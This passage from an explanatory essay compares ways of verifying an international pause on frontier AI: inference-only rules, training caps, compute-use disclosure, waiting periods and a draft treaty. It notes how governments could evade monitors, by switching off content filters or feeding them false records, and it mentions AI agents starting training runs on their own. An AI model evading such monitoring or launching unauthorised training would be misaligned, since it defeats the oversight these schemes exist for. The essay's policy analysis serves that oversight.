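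Five of the 28, including staff training and public warnings from leaders, would encourage compliance or limit the spread of dangerous technology but would not check whether anyone had complied. Scher says some of the others need much more development and some may turn out to be undesirable.

The most useful methods for finding secret projects are old ones, such as encouraging whistleblowers and watching people with the relevant skills. Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. The American financial regulator, the SEC, gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests also offering asylum to a whistleblower's family. Fairly few people would need watching, perhaps tens of thousands, because few have the skills to advance frontier AI. Many of them would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that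 total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

For declared companies, Scher favours automated checks, such as the AI code reviewers described earlier, that involve a person only when something looks wrong. Choussat and Khoja would have human inspectors look first at the jobs using the most computing power and check whether those jobs are research on better models. Both authors would also stop AI agents from starting training runs on their own.

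Such checks work best on companies whose governments want them to comply. *Beyond Training* rated 20 ways to monitor or restrict the use of AI models. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already sell, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. A government that wanted to use approved models for secret research could switch off the content filter or feed it false records.

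If AI systems learn to do research without human help, a secret project will need few people, so fewer could become whistleblowers. The project will still need chips, so finding hidden data centres, which Scher considers the hardest problem, will become even more important. One advantage is that people object less to close monitoring of an AI system than of a human researcher. Negotiators will find it harder to keep models that can automate research off the approved list if companies already sell them when the pause begins.

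Research restrictions would also intrude much further into people's lives than an inference-only rule. Scher warns that governments could misuse such restrictions for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. Monitoring a few thousand data centres carries less of that risk.

### Comparing the main alternatives

The alternatives differ in how much research they stop and how much outsiders have to see:

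| Rule | What it stops | What someone has to verify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Training and inference on known AI chips | That the sites are off and no large ones are hidden | Users lose existing services |
| Inference only | Training on monitored chips | Chip counts, traffic, approved models and spare capacity | No new models, and new equipment at every site |
| Training under a cap | Large training runs | The size of every run, and that nobody combines small ones | More complicated checks, and a cap that has to keep falling |
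| Disclosure with a research cap | Part of the research on better models | How much computing power serves each purpose | Auditors see sensitive company records |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and dangerous research | Chips, training and the work of researchers | The widest restrictions on companies and scientists |

Even a full shutdown, the strongest of these on known sites, does nothing about chips the verifier hasn't found.

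A cap on training would let hospitals fine-tune models and let safety researchers run experiments, but the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. If methods improved threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years to keep the best permitted model at the same level. The parties would have to negotiate each reduction, and companies would resist it. An inference-only rule allows no training, so it avoids this dispute, though the parties would still have to lower the size threshold for registering groups of chips.

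#### Disclosure of how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project's latest proposal would limit research on better models without banning it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) suggests that AI companies log every job on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Companies would then move computing power from research that makes models more capable to customers and safety research. In an example on the proposal's website, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to make models more capable from 66% to 20% and gives 51% to customers.

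Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to prepare a more lasting agreement.

Unlike an inference-only rule, this proposal can deal with rollouts, because it counts them as internal inference and, if they help improve a model, as part of the capped research. The same applies to an AI agent that writes code for a new training method. But somebody has to decide what each job is for, and Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition. An auditor would need to see code, data and sometimes conversations, which a company might show to a domestic auditor but not to inspectors from a rival state.

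The audits would also have to work on companies that want to cheat. In the website version, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows.

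Lifland argues that nearly every slowdown short of switching off the chips needs some form of these disclosures, because a company could break almost any rule, including an inference-only one, on chips that nobody monitors. The chip lists and job logs that auditors collect domestically would therefore still be useful if the two governments later chose a stricter agreement.

Some of Plan A's supporters now want the United States to regulate its own companies first. One is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who thinks the United States should then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. The summary suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research. Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. Lifland and colleagues make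 a similar argument. This argument is less convincing for a long pause, since Chinese companies would have time to do more of their own research.

#### Waiting periods

Another approach is to let companies train new models but make them wait before using those models for research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Amodei has also committed to trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that this wait, if it continued throughout, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of office work by about four.

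*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a version in which a company waits 10 days before deploying a new model internally, a period that could rise to 90 days. The wait begins when the company gives an auditor a hash of the model's weights. annawang would let training continue during the wait, partly because they think delaying it would create the same overhang that worries Lifland.

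Waiting periods are easier to accept than a pause, but they don't stop models from improving. Most of these estimates of delay come from the AI Futures Project, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for a strict inference-only rule between rivals.

#### Restrictions on chips, training and research together

MIRI's draft treaty would cap training, track chips and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep using existing AI. Scher explains that AI progress depends on computing power, algorithms and data, so if an agreement restricts only computing power, the other two can make up for it. The draft would also ban research that makes cheating easier to hide, such as new ways to train across distant sites.

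Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI or training methods could weaken it. An inference-only rule could replace the cap in such a treaty. This would make the rules for declared chips stricter and simpler, and the research ban would cover some of what the inference-only rule leaves out. Verifying the research ban would be much harder than checking the chips.

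### Whether to put inference first

Plan A starts with an inference-only pause because it keeps the race from getting worse while governments negotiate, and because inspectors only have to check whether anyone is training. Once training resumes, they also have to determine what each run is for and whether it is safe, and governments will take much longer to agree on rules for that.

The AI Futures Project doesn't want the pause to be permanent, because it expects any treaty to fail eventually. It points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, and thinks even a well-run indefinite pause could plausibly collapse within about a decade. A longer pause also gives secret projects more time. If the race is going to resume, the AI Futures Project would rather it resume early and under agreed rules.

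MIRI's approach is better if an agreement can last and more capable models would do little to help safety research. Plan A is better if the agreement is likely to be short-lived and those models would help a lot. The AI Futures Project agrees that the choice depends on these conditions. It says it is uncertain which approach is better, but leans towards Plan A, which it proposed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on a long pause. An inference-only rule lets operators install more chips to serve more customers, unless the parties limit the number of chips. If that number doubled every year, a forbidden training run that took 90 days at the start would take 45 days a year later and about 22 the year after. The other side would have less time each year to notice and respond.

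In Gan's economic model, two rivals can keep a pause going as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither of them more than it gains from cooperation. In one worked example, that holds for 18.9 months. It holds for 25.5 months if the two sides also do matching safety research that each can verify, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the time limit is a good reason to restrict new chips during the pause and keep monitoring costs low. According to Gan, a leader that pauses also stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because a follower advances partly by copying and has less to copy as it catches up.

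A short pause is also relevant to Lui's 1 December 2026 warning against putting most of the field's effort into inference-only checks. Lui doesn't ask researchers to switch entirely to training verification either.

One of Lui's premises is that inference-only checks show only that monitored chips run permitted models. Supporters of an inference-only rule can reply that this is enough for a first stage, since it would stop large training runs at the sites with most of the chips. That reply is reasonable if hidden sites are small and spare capacity is well accounted for, but it is weaker if approved models can already do most AI research, because permitted work could then advance AI without breaking the rule.

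Verifying training would let some of it continue, though this is arguably more demanding than verifying that data centres run only approved inference. Governments could begin with the easier inference checks, but if the pause can hold for only a year or two, as in Gan's example, they would need to start work on training verification before the pause begins. Otherwise, when the pause ends, they would have to choose between extending a weakening agreement and letting training resume unchecked.

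Lui also sees growing interest among verification researchers in putting inference first, and cites Plan A's order of work as an example. The best reply is that much of the equipment can be used to verify training as well as inference. Verifiers would still need chip registers, secure buildings, network taps and sealed rooms if training resumed, and replay can check a training step as well as an answer to a customer. Thinking Machines and DeepSeek already use software that gives repeatable results in training.

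Other parts of the work don't carry over. Traffic caps and frequent memory wipes are useful because they obstruct training, so the parties would have to remove them from any site where they allowed training. Inspectors also wouldn't learn from an inference-only system how to judge whether a new training method is dangerous. It would make sense to prioritise the shared equipment, but also to give training verification its own researchers and test sites now. Those researchers could begin with small, declared training runs at companies that volunteer, long before two governments have to rely on the results.
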